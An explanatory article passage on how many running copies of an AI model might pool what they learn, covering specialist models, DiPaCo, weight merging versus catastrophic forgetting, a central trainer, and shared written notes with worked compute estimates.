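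In the largest test, 64 specialists with 22.4 billion weights in total predicted text about as well as an ordinary model that took 2.5 times as much computation to train. The specialists could also be averaged into a single, less accurate model. Specialization was essential, since a collection of models trained on random divisions of the data did poorly.

DiPaCo, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024, keeps only part of the model separate. Its modules form many possible paths, each trained on its own group of documents. Paths that share a module synchronize it rarely, as in DiLoCo. With 256 paths of 150 million weights each, DiPaCo outperformed an ordinary billion-weight model after the same number of training steps. It needs only one path to process a text, so no site has to run the whole system.

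A population of copies could work in a similar way. A copy that needed legal knowledge would send its question to a copy that specialized in law, and the exchange would take a few kilobytes instead of gigabytes. But no single instance would have all the skills, so a problem that required law and chemistry at every step would need many exchanges, each with its own delay.

### The dispute over shared updates

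Steinhardt's and Karnofsky's forecasts rely on the fact that the hardware used to train a model can run very many copies of it. If each GPU in a cluster of 24,000 H100s generated 2,000 tokens per second, the cluster could run 1.2 million instances at 40 tokens per second each. People who expect such a "compute overhang" disagree about whether the copies could also combine what they learn.

Supporters argue that identical weights make any copy's update usable by all the others. Every large training run already combines updates that different machines calculated separately, and large reinforcement-learning systems do so even though many machines use slightly outdated weights. On this view, drift between copies makes pooling somewhat less efficient but doesn't prevent it. DiLoCo's results with different kinds of text are the best evidence for this side. Merging is also popular, and Horoi and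 colleagues note that many top models on a public leaderboard came from merges.

Sceptics reply that those machines all work on one task with similar data. When a developer fine-tunes a model on a new task, it often gets worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sceptics therefore doubt that a million separately trained copies could become one model of the same size that does every task as well as its specialist. A model with 7 billion 32-bit weights can store at most 28 GB, so at some point new knowledge must displace old. The sceptics' strongest evidence is the 17-point gap between the specialists and the averaged model in the experiments of Horoi and colleagues. The storage argument is weaker, because it is unclear how close present models are to this limit.

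Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what an update is. Supporters of merging mean small changes that copies make from nearly the same weights and share often, while sceptics mean the result of long, separate specialization. The experiments support merging in the first case and the sceptics' doubts in the second.

Some supporters also propose a system that avoids merging independent copies. Each copy would work with fixed weights and send a few kilobytes of text to a central trainer whenever it met something new or difficult. The trainer, with a few thousand accelerators, would learn from this text and regularly send the same update to every copy. This resembles the reinforcement-learning systems that already train over long distances. The objection about merging a million models would not apply, because only one model learns. That model could still forget old skills while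 learning new ones, so it would have to keep training on them.

### Notes instead of weights

Copies can also share what they learn without any training, by writing notes on what they tried and what worked. Other copies could read these notes when they face a similar task. Notes are enough to share many discoveries. For example, if a copy searches part of a large set of possibilities and finds nothing, it can tell the others in one sentence so that they don't search there again.

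If each of a million copies wrote one page a day, a day's notes would total 1.4 GB and take just over 2 seconds to send at 5 Gb/s. But the eight-accelerator machine that reads 17,000 tokens per second would need 11 hours to read them once, and they would fill a million-token context 670 times.

One solution is to summarize in stages. If a copy condensed every 100 pages into one, three stages would reduce a million pages to one but lose almost all the detail. A searchable archive would keep the detail and let each copy read only the pages relevant to its task. Archived notes also do not interfere with each other the way merged changes do, and a developer can delete any that are wrong.

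A copy may not understand a note from another copy with identical weights if the note leaves out the context the writer had. Similarly, programmers sometimes struggle to follow code they wrote the night before because they no longer remember what they were thinking. Skills that take practice are even harder to convey in a note, and the reader has to process the note again for every new task.

Training on a page can take less computation in total than this repeated reading. Training on a page once takes about three times as much computation as reading it. If a model needs 1,000 differently worded versions to learn the content reliably, writing those versions and training on them would take about as much computation as 4,000 readings. A million copies that each read the page once a day would reach 4,000 readings within minutes, but ten copies would take more than a year.
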